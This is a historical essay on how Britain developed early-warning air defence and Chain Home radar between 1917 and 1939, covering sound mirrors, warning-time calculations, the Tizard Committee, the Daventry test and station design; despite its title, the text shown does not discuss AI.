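# Chain Home: how Britain built its radar and air defence system before 1939, and what its lead time implies for defences against AI

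## How Britain expected to be bombed, 1917–1934

Chain Home was a line of radar stations that Britain built along its coast from 1936 to give early warning of air raids. Radar finds objects by the radio waves they reflect, and the British called it RDF until 1943. The stations reported to a larger organisation, which historians call the Dowding system after Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led RAF Fighter Command from its formation in July 1936. The system combined radar with volunteer observers, telephone lines, map rooms and ground-to-air radio, so that controllers could send fighters to meet a particular raid. Its main test was the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, when the German air force tried to win control of the sky over southern England. The radar dated from 1935, but much of the rest of the system grew out of the bombing of London in the First World War.

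### The Gothas and the London Air Defence Area

German airships, the Zeppelins, had bombed Britain since January 1915. They crossed the North Sea slowly and used radio freely to find their position, so British listening stations could often follow them for hours. In the summer of 1917 the Germans began sending Gotha bombers, aeroplanes that were faster and much smaller. By day their crews did not need radio bearings, so the listening stations heard nothing. On 25 May sixteen bombers raided Folkestone and caused 286 casualties. On 13 June fourteen reached London in daylight, killed 162 people and injured 432. According to Judkins's *Sound and fury*, a history of early British air defence, only five of the 94 defending aircraft saw the Gothas, and none shot one down.

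The pilots had taken off too late to reach the bombers' height. Warning time is the number of minutes between detecting a raid and its arrival at the target, and most of British air defence over the next twenty years aimed to increase that time or waste less of it.

The War Cabinet gave the problem to the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, and the South African general Jan Smuts, who took eight days to recommend a single commander for London's guns and fighters. Major General E. B. Ashmore, a gunner who could also fly, had the job by the end of July. He set up the London Air Defence Area, with a belt of guns twenty-five miles east of London and a fighter zone behind it. Dedicated telephone lines ran from observers, sound detectors and radio listeners to a war room at Horse Guards, where coloured lights on a map showed the track and timing of each raid. Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great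 Britain* notes that a report could reach the war room within a minute of being made, and fighters could be airborne within another five minutes. On 22 August a radio message from a lightship gave the gunners thirty minutes' notice, and the defenders brought down three of ten Gotha bombers.

The Germans switched to night raids, which were much harder to stop. The night defence began to work only in the spring of 1918, when some fighters had radio receivers and controllers could talk to the pilots. On 19 May six of thirty raiders were lost, and the raids on London ended. The system's effectiveness is open to some argument. *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, the opening chapter of Britain's official history of home defence, puts losses at about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within reach of the defences, and dates fully centralised control to the months after the last raid.

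Smuts's second report, in August 1917, encouraged bombing rather than defence. In it he foresaw "absolutely no limit" to the independent use of aircraft in war, and it led to the creation of the RAF, a separate air force whose tasks included bombing Germany. The RAF therefore inherited both Ashmore's defences and the belief that bombers would decide the next war.

### What the 1920s kept

Britain dismantled nearly all of its home air defences after the war. At the Armistice they had sixteen fighter squadrons, 480 anti-aircraft guns and 706 searchlights. By the end of 1920 London had no gun or searchlight in place, and the RAF had no fighter squadron assigned specifically to home defence. From 1919 the government planned on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, and successive cabinets renewed that assumption until 1932.

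Few people expected war with France, but planners needed a force to measure Britain's against when they began rebuilding its air defences. In 1922 France had about three hundred bombers and three hundred fighters within reach of London, while Britain had fewer than forty comparable aircraft, and relations between the two countries were worsening over German reparations. The Cabinet approved a home defence force of twenty-three squadrons in 1922 and raised it to fifty-two in June 1923.

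Two committees shaped this force, both working from Ashmore's model. The first, under Air Commodore J. M. Steel and Colonel W. H. Bartholomew, laid out an "aircraft fighting zone" fifteen miles deep, divided into sectors and curving round London from Cambridgeshire to Salisbury Plain. In the fifty-two squadron version, the zone was thirty-five miles back from the coast. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* explains that this was the distance planners calculated a bomber would cover while fighters waiting on their airfields took off and climbed to 14,000 feet.

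In 1924 the second committee, under Major General C. F. Romer, dealt with command and reporting. Its work led to the Observer Corps, whose volunteers tracked aircraft by eye and ear and telephoned their reports to a local centre. The centres had direct lines to a headquarters at Uxbridge, and posts near a fighter sector also had a direct line to that sector. From 1925 a single commander directed bombers, fighters, guns and searchlights, with a subordinate running the fighters and ground defences from an operations room. According to Alexander, no other country had an integrated air defence, and some historians now credit the system's continuity for the victory of 1940.

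The plan was for a complete system, but money came late and recruits were few. The government first hoped to have the fifty-two squadrons by the end of 1926, then put the date back to 1936 and later to 1938. By 1928 the Observer Corps had formed only four of its eighteen planned groups, and there were enough gunners for less than half the weapons meant for inner London. When the ten-year assumption lapsed in 1932, the RAF had forty-two squadrons, but the communications were incomplete and the official history calls the warning system "notoriously inadequate".

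Lead time is the time between starting to build a defence and the arrival of the threat it must meet. British governments of the 1920s were using up theirs without knowing how much they had. In hindsight, Britain had seven years left in 1932, and the official historian thinks how it used them matters more than the faults of that year.

### The case for bombers

The public expected something far worse than the Gothas. Airpower experts predicted a "knock-out blow" at the start of a war, in which fleets of bombers would arrive with little warning, kill hundreds of thousands of civilians within weeks or days, and leave refugees begging for peace on any terms. *Spectre and spectacle* (2023) traces this vision and finds its most succinct expression in a speech by Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and the leading figure in the coalition government. On 10 November 1932 he told the House of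 Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed, and that "the bomber will always get through".

He gave a reason, which the many people who quoted him usually left out. In the text reprinted in *A Fear for the Future* (2020), by the Washington think tank CSIS, he asked his listeners to consider the volume of air around any large town. Defenders must watch all of it, because an attacker needs only one way in. He concluded that the only defence was offence, repeating the view of the Air Staff, the RAF's planning body.

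Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, had believed since 1916 that an air force had to attack to win. He compared air war to football, in which a side that only guards its goal cannot win, and he thought planners should first settle how many bombers they needed and give the remainder to defence. In 1923 he wanted thirty-nine bomber squadrons and thirteen fighter squadrons, but his senior officers, some of whom had run the wartime defences, persuaded him to accept thirty-five and seventeen. The bombers were meant to deter an enemy, who might not attack if he expected retaliation, and to reduce any raids by bombing his airfields and factories. Even in 1934, with Germany rearming, the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Edward Ellington, refused to add fighters at the bombers' expense until all fifty-two planned squadrons existed.

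The doctrine rested on thin evidence. In 1922 the elder statesman Arthur Balfour warned that 75 tons of bombs a day would make London uninhabitable, but according to the official history there was little to support him. The RAF's own exercises also counted against the doctrine. The defenders intercepted half the raids in 1927. In 1928 only nine of fifty-seven day raids evaded them, and in 1931 they met 83 per cent of day raids on London and 46 per cent of night raids. Alexander calls Baldwin's line disingenuous for this reason, and suggests that saying "some bombers" would have been accurate. He adds that Baldwin wanted to advance the disarmament talks at Geneva, and an alarming sentence might help.

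But the exercise figures came from trials against slow aircraft. Whether they would hold against faster bombers depended on how early the defenders could detect an approaching raid.

### Sound mirrors and the warning-time sum

Before radar, the only way to detect an aircraft beyond sight, if its crew kept off the radio, was to listen for it. The Army built sound mirrors along the south and east coasts. These were concrete dishes and walls, up to 200 feet long, that gathered engine noise from over the sea. At a dish, an operator moved a listening trumpet until the sound was strongest, then read off its direction. The walls used a row of microphones instead. Bearings from two mirrors gave the aircraft's position.

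The sound mirrors worked, but their range varied. In October 1917 the mirror at Fan Bay, near Dover, picked up raiders 12 to 15 miles out that the gun crews could not hear. Kent County Council's *Scheduled Monument* entry gives the later mirrors at Greatstone a range of 8 to 24 miles in favourable conditions, while its *Sound Mirror* record gives 8 to 15 miles for the type as a whole. Jordan reports that in the 1934 air exercise the mirrors located every raid sent against the areas they covered, but at widely varying distances, sometimes when the raid was almost overhead.

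Bomber speeds rose from around 80 mph to some 240 mph between the wars. An 80 mph bomber detected 20 miles away would arrive in fifteen minutes. The table below gives warning times for a 200 mph bomber, which covers a mile in 0.3 minutes. The second column is for a target on the coast. The third adds the ten and a half minutes the bomber would take to fly the 35 miles from the coast to the fighting zone in front of London.

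| Distance offshore at detection | Minutes to the coast at 200 mph | Minutes to the fighting zone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 miles | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 miles | 6 | 16.5 |
| 100 miles | 30 | 40.5 |

These numbers slightly overstate the warning that listening for aircraft could give. Engine noise takes about a minute and a half to travel 20 miles, and the bomber comes 5 miles closer in that time, so the warning is about four and a half minutes rather than six.

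Fighters needed time to climb. The Bristol Bulldog, a fighter of 1929, took fourteen and a half minutes to reach 20,000 feet. The Hawker Fury, the RAF's fastest climber at the start of the 1930s, took just over seven and a half. Ashmore's organisation needed another six minutes to pass a report and get fighters off the ground, so the Fury needed about thirteen and a half minutes in all, and the Bulldog more than twenty.

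An acoustic mirror therefore gave neither the Fury nor the Bulldog enough warning to intercept a raid on a coastal town. Over the fighting zone, a Fury squadron with 20 miles' notice would arrive with three minutes to spare, minus the time the sound took to reach the mirror, and a Bulldog squadron would arrive late. Bombers often flew at 15,000 feet or so, which would have helped the Bulldog. The fifty-two squadron scheme included only three squadrons of fast interceptors like the Fury. Quicker drill could save some minutes, but not enough to make up for the short detection range. With detection at 100 miles, even the Bulldog would have had twenty minutes to spare, enough for a controller to see where the raid was going before committing any squadrons.

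The alternative was to keep fighters permanently in the air. The Ashburton Guardian's *Air Defence* (1935) shows that by July 1935 people were openly discussing such patrols, with a commander aloft to position his force at different heights. If every squadron on patrol required one more climbing or coming home and another refuelling, keeping one squadron over each of ten sectors would take thirty squadrons, with no allowance for repairs, night flying or tired pilots. The 1923 scheme allotted fourteen fighter squadrons to those sectors, and in early 1934 the RAF had only thirteen at home. Patrols would also spread aircraft thinly along the whole front, while the enemy would arrive in one place. Keeping fighters on the ground until they were needed would take far fewer squadrons, provided someone could warn them in time.

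### The exercise of July 1934

Histories of radar often begin with the RAF's 1934 air exercise, treating it as proof that the old defences had failed. Penley writes in *Early Radar History* (2002) that well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance. Other histories put the figure at 70 per cent. Accounts printed at the time support a less severe judgement of the defences.

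The exercise ran from 23 to 27 July. "Southland" sent bombers against "Northland", whose capital was London, and between 350 and 400 aircraft took part. The Daily Telegraph's report, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *War in the Air* together with the Air Ministry's official narrative, counts 120 bombers against ninety fighters on the opening day. That afternoon, thirty-six bombers in three squadrons flew to the Air Ministry without meeting a fighter, and crews bombed seven targets in the London area, definitely hitting four. The official narrative attributed the defence's poor performance partly to overloaded communications. The defenders did better on the first night, when they intercepted thirty-three of thirty-nine raids. On the last night they intercepted twenty-nine of forty, and in the closing daylight attacks seven squadrons out of nine, according to the Northern Advocate's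 *Air Raid Experiments* (1934).

The figure of 70 per cent comes from The Spectator's *The Air Attacks on London*, which a week later cited official communiqués admitting that "perhaps 70 per cent." of the raiders had reached their objectives. This is compatible with the interception counts, because the rules required bomber crews to hold formation and fly on to the target even after fighters had caught them. Later retellings changed "reached the target" to "unopposed". The official narrative is the better authority, but it gives no total for the whole exercise, so the share of bombers that were unopposed remains unknown. On the nights with published counts, it was between about 15 and 28 per cent of raids.

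The Spectator explained that the RAF's mock raids were meant to test cooperation between regular squadrons and part-time ground units, not to discover whether it could defend London. Targets were brightly lit and the bombers had no escorts. Officials put the raiders' notional losses on one night at 33 per cent. At that rate, a force would be below a third of its strength after three raids, though officials admitted that a real enemy would choose misty nights. On one occasion mist kept the fighters on the ground while raiders notionally bombed Marble Arch.

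None of this calmed the public. Baldwin introduced the government's plan to expand the RAF that month, and Labour's leader in the Lords, Lord Ponsonby, quoted his 1932 speech against him. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019), a post on a blog about the history of air power, finds the phrase in British newspapers more than five times as often in 1934 as in 1933. Just over half of the 1934 uses were in the last third of July. The plan would still leave the home force with more bomber squadrons than fighter squadrons, forty-one to twenty-eight.

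The RAF drew a narrower lesson, that its fighters needed more time. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Aerial Defence* (1934) praised the Observer Corps, which had followed two squadrons for more than a hundred miles one night, and reported that some fighters might move inland from the south coast to gain a little more time. Air Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded the home defences, had already held a conference on how to reorganise them against Germany. The conference wanted a deeper fighting zone, but found that the zone could move towards the sea only if something detected enemy aircraft before they crossed the coast, and the sound mirrors could not guarantee that.

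In October 1934 Dowding, then in charge of RAF research and supply, went to Romney Marsh for a demonstration of a sound mirror, but a passing milk cart drowned it out. A. P. Rowe, the Air Ministry scientist who went with him, came back worried enough to read through the ministry's files on air defence. His alarm helped bring about the committee of scientists under Henry Tizard.

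## From a question about death rays to a working radar, 1934–1935

Rowe warned his director, Harry Wimperis, in writing that Britain was likely to lose any war that began within ten years unless science found some new way to help air defence (Bournemouth University, *Radar Recollections*). Wimperis, the Air Ministry's first Director of Scientific Research, knew how little work there was to build on. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a sub-committee of government scientists had reported in 1928 that sound was the only method of detection with "any hope of success" for the present. The sub-committee stopped work that November.

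Wimperis was also curious about death rays. Inventors had been offering them to the armed services for ten years, and there were rumours that Germany had one. The Air Ministry promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, and nobody claimed it. Physiology News relates that on 14 October 1934 Wimperis raised the subject over lunch with A. V. Hill, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist. Hill suggested asking the radio section of the National Physical Laboratory how much power it would take to boil a kilogram of water at various distances.

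On 12 November Wimperis proposed that the Secretary of State for Air, Lord Londonderry, set up a committee of outside scientists, and Londonderry agreed. It was named the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, but most people called it the Tizard Committee after its chairman, Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London. It was to consider how far recent advances in science could strengthen the existing defences against hostile aircraft. Hill, the physicist Patrick Blackett and Wimperis joined, and Rowe was secretary. The committee reported to the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main defence planning body, through a sub-committee on which Tizard also sat, so the scientists had a short route to ministers.

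### The death-ray sum

In January 1935 Wimperis consulted Robert Watson-Watt, superintendent of the National Physical Laboratory's Radio Research Station near Slough, about any ray that might cause "structural damage or functional derangement in enemy aircraft or their crews" (Bushell, quoting the Royal Society's archives). Watson-Watt gave the calculation to Arnold Wilkins, one of his staff, without explaining its purpose. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, the question was how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 km and a height of 1 km. Eight pints is roughly the amount of blood in a man's body, and 105°F is a dangerous fever. Wilkins guessed that somebody wanted a death ray.

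Warming eight pints of water by 7°F takes only about 74 kilojoules, which a modern 3-kilowatt kettle supplies in 25 seconds. The difficulty is that radio waves spread out, so hardly any of the power reaches the target.

In his reply to the ministry, Watson-Watt considered a much easier case, in which the ray had to warm a man by 2°C in ten minutes at only 600 metres. He calculated that this would take 30 megawatts, even if the man absorbed all the radiation that struck him and the aerial concentrated the beam about 160 times. Robert Hanbury Brown, who later worked under Watson-Watt, gives these figures in *Radar Personalities*.

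A rough check gives much the same answer. Warming a 75 kg man by 2°C in ten minutes takes about 875 watts. At 600 metres, power radiated equally in all directions is spread over a sphere of 4.5 million square metres, so a man who presents one square metre to the transmitter catches one part in 4.5 million. The transmitter would have to radiate about 4 gigawatts, or 25 megawatts if the aerial concentrated the power towards him. Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, gives about 5 gigawatts for the death ray, which appears to be Watson-Watt's calculation without the aerial's concentration. The BBC's short-wave station at Daventry radiated 10 kilowatts, 1/2,500 of the smaller figure. A metal aircraft would also shield its crew and engine.

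This ruled out a German death ray as well as a British one. When Wilkins reported the result, Watson-Watt asked how else they could help the Air Ministry. Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their very-high-frequency reception. If aircraft reflected enough radio energy to do that, a receiver might be able to detect them. Watson-Watt ended his reply by offering figures on the "still difficult, but less unpromising, problem of radio detection". The Tizard Committee discussed the reply at its first meeting, on 28 January, and asked for the figures.

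### The wing as an aerial

Wilkins treated the bomber as a radio aerial. An incoming wave makes a metal rod half its wavelength long resonate, driving a strong current along it, and that current sends out a wave of its own. He assumed a typical night bomber had metal wings about 25 metres across, so a transmitter working at a wavelength of 50 metres, or 6 MHz, would make them act as a half-wave aerial.

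Austin reconstructs the working from the numbers that Watson-Watt quoted. The aircraft is 6 km up and 6 km away along the ground, so the straight-line distance is 8.5 km. At a distance of *r* metres, each ampere of current in a half-wave transmitting aerial produces a field of 60/*r* volts per metre. The ground reflects a second wave, which doubles the field if the aerial stands at the right height, about 18 metres for a target at this angle. The rest follows in three steps, for each ampere in the transmitting aerial:

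1. The field at the aircraft is 120 ÷ 8,500, or 14.1 millivolts per metre.
2. This field drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes along the wings, provided they lie parallel to it.
3. The wings radiate the energy again, and about 15 microvolts per metre arrive back at the transmitter.

Watson-Watt's own figure for the last step was about 20 microvolts, because he calculated for the point directly beneath the aircraft, 6 km from it rather than 8.5. Broadcasting stations of the time ran about 15 amperes in their aerials, which would give an echo of 300 microvolts per metre. He cut this to about 100 to allow for losses, and ordinary receivers could detect that. He admitted he was nervous that the answer was wrong by a factor of ten, but thought even that would not be fatal.

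The example assumed favourable conditions, with the aircraft nearby and its wings at the best angle. The field weakens in proportion to distance on the way out and again on the way back, so an aircraft ten times farther away returns a hundredth of the field. At 85 km, the 100 microvolts would fall to one, and to even less for a low-flying aircraft, because the reflection from the ground then partly cancels the signal. Useful warning would need much more power than a broadcasting station had, and taller aerials.

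### The February memorandum

Watson-Watt set out the scheme in a secret memorandum, which histories date differently. Austin says the Air Ministry received a first draft on 12 February 1935, other accounts date the paper to 14 February, and according to the IET Archives entry for *Detection and Location of Aircraft by Radio Methods*, the committee had it on 27 February. The dates probably belong to successive versions. Hanbury Brown notes that the draft's title mentioned only detection and that "and location" was added later.

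The paper began with the light, heat, and radio noise from engine ignition that an aircraft gives off. An enemy could mask all of these, so the defenders would have to send out their own radio waves and look for the reflection. Watson-Watt proposed sending the waves in short pulses, which would let a transmitter reach much higher power for an instant and would also show the aircraft's distance. Measuring that distance from three stations would fix the aircraft's position. Alternatively, one station could measure the distance and use a cathode-ray direction-finder for the bearing and elevation.

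His station already had experience of both halves of the problem. According to the UK Solar System Data Centre's *The invention of Radar*, radio scientists measured the height of the ionosphere, the electrically conducting layers of the upper atmosphere, by timing reflections from it, and found the direction of thunderstorms from the radio noise of lightning.

None of the physics was new. In 1931, two scientists at an Army signals laboratory had proposed detecting objects with radio pulses, but the War Office was not interested. Watson-Watt wrote in his own history, *British Radar in WW2* (1945), that all the elements of a radio system existed well before 1934, and that many people had thought of one and dismissed it as impracticable. He credited the change to bringing together people who could frame the military question and people who could answer it. He had played the leading part in that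 arrangement, but the Army's earlier refusal supports his account. He was less generous to others when describing his own role. For decades most histories credited radar to him alone, though both the suggestion and the calculation came from Wilkins.

### The Daventry test

Wimperis asked Dowding for £10,000 to develop the idea. According to Penley, Dowding was interested but wanted a simple practical demonstration before he committed scarce money. Austin writes that he provided the money straight away, but Purbeck Radar, like Penley, puts the demonstration first.

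Building a transmitter would have taken months, so Wilkins suggested borrowing one. The BBC broadcast to the Empire from Daventry, in Northamptonshire, on 49.8 metres, almost exactly the wavelength he had used in his calculations. On 25 February he and a driver took a Morris van, a former ambulance that served as the station's travelling laboratory, to a field near the village of Weedon, about 10 km from the transmitter. They brought a receiver that the laboratory had used to measure the ionosphere. *How RADAR was born*, from The RAF at Omaha Beach, explains that the signal coming straight from Daventry would have been too strong, so the site needed hills that weakened it without blocking it completely.

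Wilkins cancelled most of what remained by using two horizontal aerials 5 metres apart, one behind the other as seen from Daventry. The direct wave reached the farther aerial a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees, after the nearer one. He adjusted a phase changer until the two signals opposed each other and the spot on the cathode-ray tube hardly moved. A wave reflected from an aircraft overhead reached both aerials at nearly the same instant, so the adjustment did not cancel it and the spot moved.

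The trace also rose and fell, because the echo alternately reinforced and weakened the little direct signal that was left. As the aircraft flew, the length of the echo's path changed, and each 50-metre change took the combined signal through one complete rise and fall.

On the morning of 26 February Flight Lieutenant R. S. Blucke flew a Heyford bomber up and down the beam while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched the screen. According to Austin's 1999 paper, everything went exactly to plan. But in a fuller account that he wrote later, from which IET Archives publishes extracts, Blucke's first run was well to the east of the agreed path and the screen showed nothing. On the next run, closer to the van, the trace began what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", and it did so again on the run after that. Hanbury Brown counts three passes with visible echoes, each lasting about four minutes.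 The observers estimated that they had followed the bomber for about 8 miles.

The test showed that a real aircraft reflected enough energy for an existing receiver to detect, which was what Dowding had wanted to know. Watson-Watt later claimed to have exclaimed that Britain had become an island again, but the result was more modest. Daventry transmitted continuously, so the observers could not time an echo to work out the aircraft's distance. Nor could they determine its height or direction. They knew when it was coming and roughly where it would fly, and they still missed it once.

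The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year, a little more than Wimperis had asked for. The day after the test, a minister told the House of Commons that a committee of scientists was looking into defence against air attack. According to Hansard (1935), the official record of debates, he named the committee's outside members but did not mention radio.

### Timing an echo

To find an aircraft's distance, the receiver has to know when the wave left. A pulsed transmitter sends out a very short burst and then goes silent, and the time until the echo returns gives the distance:

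R = ct/2

Here *R* is the distance to the aircraft, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 km a second) and *t* is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. For an aircraft 100 miles away, the round trip is 200 miles, or 322 km, and the echo returns after about 1.07 milliseconds. Each mile of distance adds 10.7 microseconds, which Watson-Watt rounded to ten in his explanation for general readers.

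A cathode-ray tube can measure such times easily. Each time a pulse leaves, a spot of light starts moving across the tube from left to right at a steady speed, and an echo briefly deflects it, leaving a notch in the line. The notch's distance from the left edge shows the aircraft's distance on a scale marked in miles. Watson-Watt's transmitter sent 25 pulses a second, and each trace fell on top of the last, so the notch looked steady and moved slowly along the scale as the aircraft moved.

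The gap between pulses was 40 milliseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 3,700 miles away. Detecting aircraft required a much shorter gap, but the ionosphere sent back echoes from as far as 1,000 miles. If the gap had been too short, some of these would have arrived after the next pulse and looked like echoes from something nearby.

Pulsing also made the high power practical. Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration* gives the early transmitter 100 kilowatts in pulses of 20 microseconds. At 25 pulses a second, it transmitted for only a two-thousandth of the time, so its average output was 50 watts. The drawback was some loss of detail. A 20-microsecond pulse is 6 km long, so the echoes of two aircraft overlapped on the tube if their distances from the station differed by less than 3 km.

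### Orfordness, May to December 1935

Watson-Watt's team had three scientific officers and six assistants. On 13 May 1935, eleven weeks after the Daventry test, they began work at Orfordness, a shingle spit on the Suffolk coast with a disused airfield. The site had sound buildings, open sea in front and an RAF experimental station nearby to provide aircraft. As cover, they said they were studying the ionosphere.

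Edward Bowen built the transmitter, and Wilkins and L. H. Bainbridge-Bell built the receiver. For the first month they saw many echoes from the upper atmosphere but none that they could firmly attribute to an aircraft. The Tizard Committee visited in mid-June and saw no convincing result, though Watson-Watt always insisted that he had spotted one. On 17 June, after the committee had left, the team picked up something at 17 miles and followed it until it vanished. Watson-Watt telephoned the seaplane station at Felixstowe and learned that a flying boat had just landed.

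Bowen kept raising the transmitter's voltage, rebuilding the transmitter when its valves began to arc, and the range grew through the summer. The table converts each range to minutes of warning, assuming a 200 mph bomber as in the earlier sound-mirror calculation.

| 1935 | Greatest range, about | Warning at the coast, 200 mph bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 17 miles | 5 minutes |
| End of July | 39 miles | 12 minutes |
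| September | 40 miles | 12 minutes |
| End of the year | 80 miles | 24 minutes |

In June, radar did no better than a sound mirror on a good day. The July figure, from the Air Ministry history, is for aircraft that the team knew were there; for aircraft it did not know about, the range was 33 miles. Even 12 minutes of warning was slightly too little for a Hawker Fury to meet a raid on a coastal town. The 80-mile range at the end of the year gave enough time for the Fury and even for the slower Bulldog. These were the best results of trained scientists watching a few aircraft at a time, and the RAF wanted 100 miles.

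A trial on 24 July showed that the trace could reveal the number of aircraft as well as their distance. The team was following a Wallace aircraft out to 34 miles and photographing the screen when an unexpected echo appeared between 15 and 20 miles away. The echoes of two aircraft flying close together drift in and out of step, so their combined echo swells to about twice its average height on the screen and then sinks almost to nothing. With three aircraft, it flickers faster and does not disappear. The observers concluded that the echo came from three aircraft, and then that one had left the others. After landing, the Wallace's pilot confirmed that he had seen three Hawker Harts, one of which had broken away.

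The trials also showed an error in Wilkins's theory. New broadcasting stations began to crowd the 50-metre band, so the team moved to 26 metres and later to about 13. Wilkins had expected weaker echoes on wavelengths that no longer matched the wings, but the shorter waves worked just as well. The radar did not depend on the wings being half a wavelength across, although that argument had won the project a test and a budget.

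By September Watson-Watt was confident enough to propose a chain of stations 20 miles apart along the east coast. To save money, only every other station would have a transmitter, and the receivers between them would use their neighbours' pulses. As the radar's range grew, such close spacing soon became unnecessary. He wanted to build one full-scale station at once, then a group covering the Thames Estuary, then the rest of the east and south coasts. By then the team had worked out how to use pairs of receiving aerials to find an aircraft's direction, and was testing a way to use them to find its height.

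On 19 December 1935 the government ordered five stations to cover the approaches to London, at a cost of £60,000. They were due by August 1936 but were late. The order was nearly five times the first year's budget, and the ministry placed it less than ten months after the Heyford's flight, before anyone had built a full-scale station or directed a fighter by radar. Work on the sound mirrors ended.

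### Lindemann's objections

By then the Tizard Committee was quarrelling. Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford and a close friend of Winston Churchill, had campaigned for research into air defence before the committee existed, writing to The Times in August 1934 that a defeatist attitude to bombing was inexcusable until the resources of science had been exhausted. He wanted a body with more authority than an advisory committee. The *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981) lists an unsigned draft, probably his, for replacing Tizard's committee with another under a chairman of Cabinet rank.

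The Air Ministry had invited Lindemann to join Tizard's group by February 1935, but he joined only that summer. According to Glueckstein (2022), Baldwin, by then Prime Minister, offered Churchill a seat on the ministerial sub-committee for air defence research, and Churchill accepted on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's group.

According to the International Churchill Society, Lindemann wanted the committee to put infra-red detection and aerial mines ahead of radar. Infra-red was attractive because every aircraft engine gives off heat, and a detector that only receives has no transmission for an enemy to jam or trace. Such a detector might also be small enough for a night fighter. But cloud absorbs infra-red, and the detectors of the time were not sensitive enough to find an aircraft at long range.

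The mines were small explosive charges that aircraft would drop in a bomber's path, with wires to catch on its wings. Lindemann was addressing a real gap, because radar could find a bomber but could not shoot it down, and at night a fighter pilot might fail to see his target even after a good warning. A mine could work without anyone seeing the bomber. But aircraft had to lay the mines across the raid's path, so their crews had to know the path in advance. Mines depended on early warning as much as fighters did, which was a strong reason to develop radar first.

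Accounts differ on how far Lindemann opposed radar itself. Bowen remembered him as hostile to it and the committee as "Lindemann versus the rest". According to Churchill Archive, both Lindemann and Churchill were lukewarm at first and persuaded later. Glueckstein reports that Lindemann told Churchill in a letter in February 1936 that he was "an enthusiastic believer" in Watson-Watt's work, and that in June he arranged for Churchill and Watson-Watt to meet. At the meeting, Watson-Watt complained that the Air Ministry was slowing him down by pushing an abnormal job through its normal machinery. Bowen was on the other side of the quarrel and wrote long afterwards, so the 1936 letter deserves more weight. By then Lindemann's dispute with Tizard was mostly over priorities and pace, and Watson-Watt agreed with Lindemann on pace.

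The committee broke up because Lindemann took his complaints to Churchill, who used them against Tizard among ministers. Tizard's reply survives in a 1936 file, under the title *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*. He wrote that he did not mind Lindemann discussing the work with Churchill if it produced new ideas, but that ill-founded criticism could only "retard progress". He would enjoy working with Lindemann as part of a team. Otherwise he saw no way for them to go on without continual friction, and he had said so to the Air Secretary, Lord Swinton.

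In July Lindemann sent Rowe two letters criticising the committee's draft report. Three members resigned, and on 3 September 1936 Swinton dissolved the committee. He re-formed it on 2 November, again under Tizard and without Lindemann. The new member was Edward Appleton, whom Hansard (1937) lists alongside Hill, Blackett and Wimperis. Appleton had pioneered the use of radio to measure the ionosphere, so he knew more than Lindemann about radar, the committee's most important work.

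Churchill did not accept that the right side had won. In a June 1938 letter, now catalogued as *Churchill's frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee*, he compared the ministerial sub-committee's work to a "slow-motion picture" and rated Lindemann's insight above that of anyone else he knew. Lindemann joined the sub-committee in December 1938, and in May 1939 he was still sending Churchill comments on trials of small aerial mines.

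## How a Chain Home station found an aircraft

The stations that the government ordered in December 1935 had a harder job than the apparatus at Orfordness. RAF crews would have to use them to watch a long stretch of coast day and night and report the distance, direction and height of every approaching aircraft. Watson-Watt's team worked out most of the design between 1936 and 1938, and the RAF kept its main features until the end of the war. *The Chain Home radar system* (Neale, 1985) describes in detail the type used on the east and south-east coasts, which eventually had 21 stations from the Isle of Wight to Orkney.

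### A floodlight that never moved

Chain Home's aerials stayed still and sent every pulse out over a wide arc of sky, whereas most later radars sweep a narrow beam round the horizon. Any aircraft inside the arc returned an echo. Neale puts the arc at about 100 degrees wide, as does Scanlan's personal reminiscence, *Chain Home Radar*. Brown's *Radar in Scotland* (2026) puts it at about 60. These sources may draw the edge in different places, because the power faded gradually on either side of the "line of shoot", the direction the station faced.

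The transmitting aerial was a vertical stack of eight horizontal metal rods, each half a wavelength long, or 5 to 6.5 metres on the main band of 10 to 13 metres. Steel towers about 360 feet high held the stack, whose middle was 215 feet above the ground. A second rod behind each of the eight reflected its radiation forwards, so little went inland. Watson-Watt explained that this kept aircraft over Britain from confusing the picture. A few hundred yards away, four timber towers 240 feet high carried the receiving aerials.

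The electrical firm Metropolitan-Vickers adapted the transmitter from one it had designed for the short-wave station at Rugby. According to Neale, its engineers had no experience with anything like the 300-kilowatt pulse required. They also had to make the transmitter emit almost nothing between pulses, because the receiver was so close that more than a few millionths of a watt would have drowned out the echoes. The stations radiated about 350 kilowatts during each pulse, and later 750.

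Watson-Watt put the echo at little more than one part in a million million million of the power transmitted, so a 350-kilowatt pulse returned as about a third of a millionth of a millionth of a watt. A narrow beam would have put more power on each aircraft, but Watson-Watt admitted that nobody could make a powerful one in 1935. He insisted that his team would have chosen the floodlight anyway, because the first need was a constant watch over the whole coast, and operators had to be able to measure one formation without losing sight of the others. He was defending his own design ten years later, but the RAF did keep the floodlight after it had rotating beams. The floodlight also refreshed every echo 25 times a second, so on a screen that faded slowly, a weak echo built up over many traces while random noise did not.

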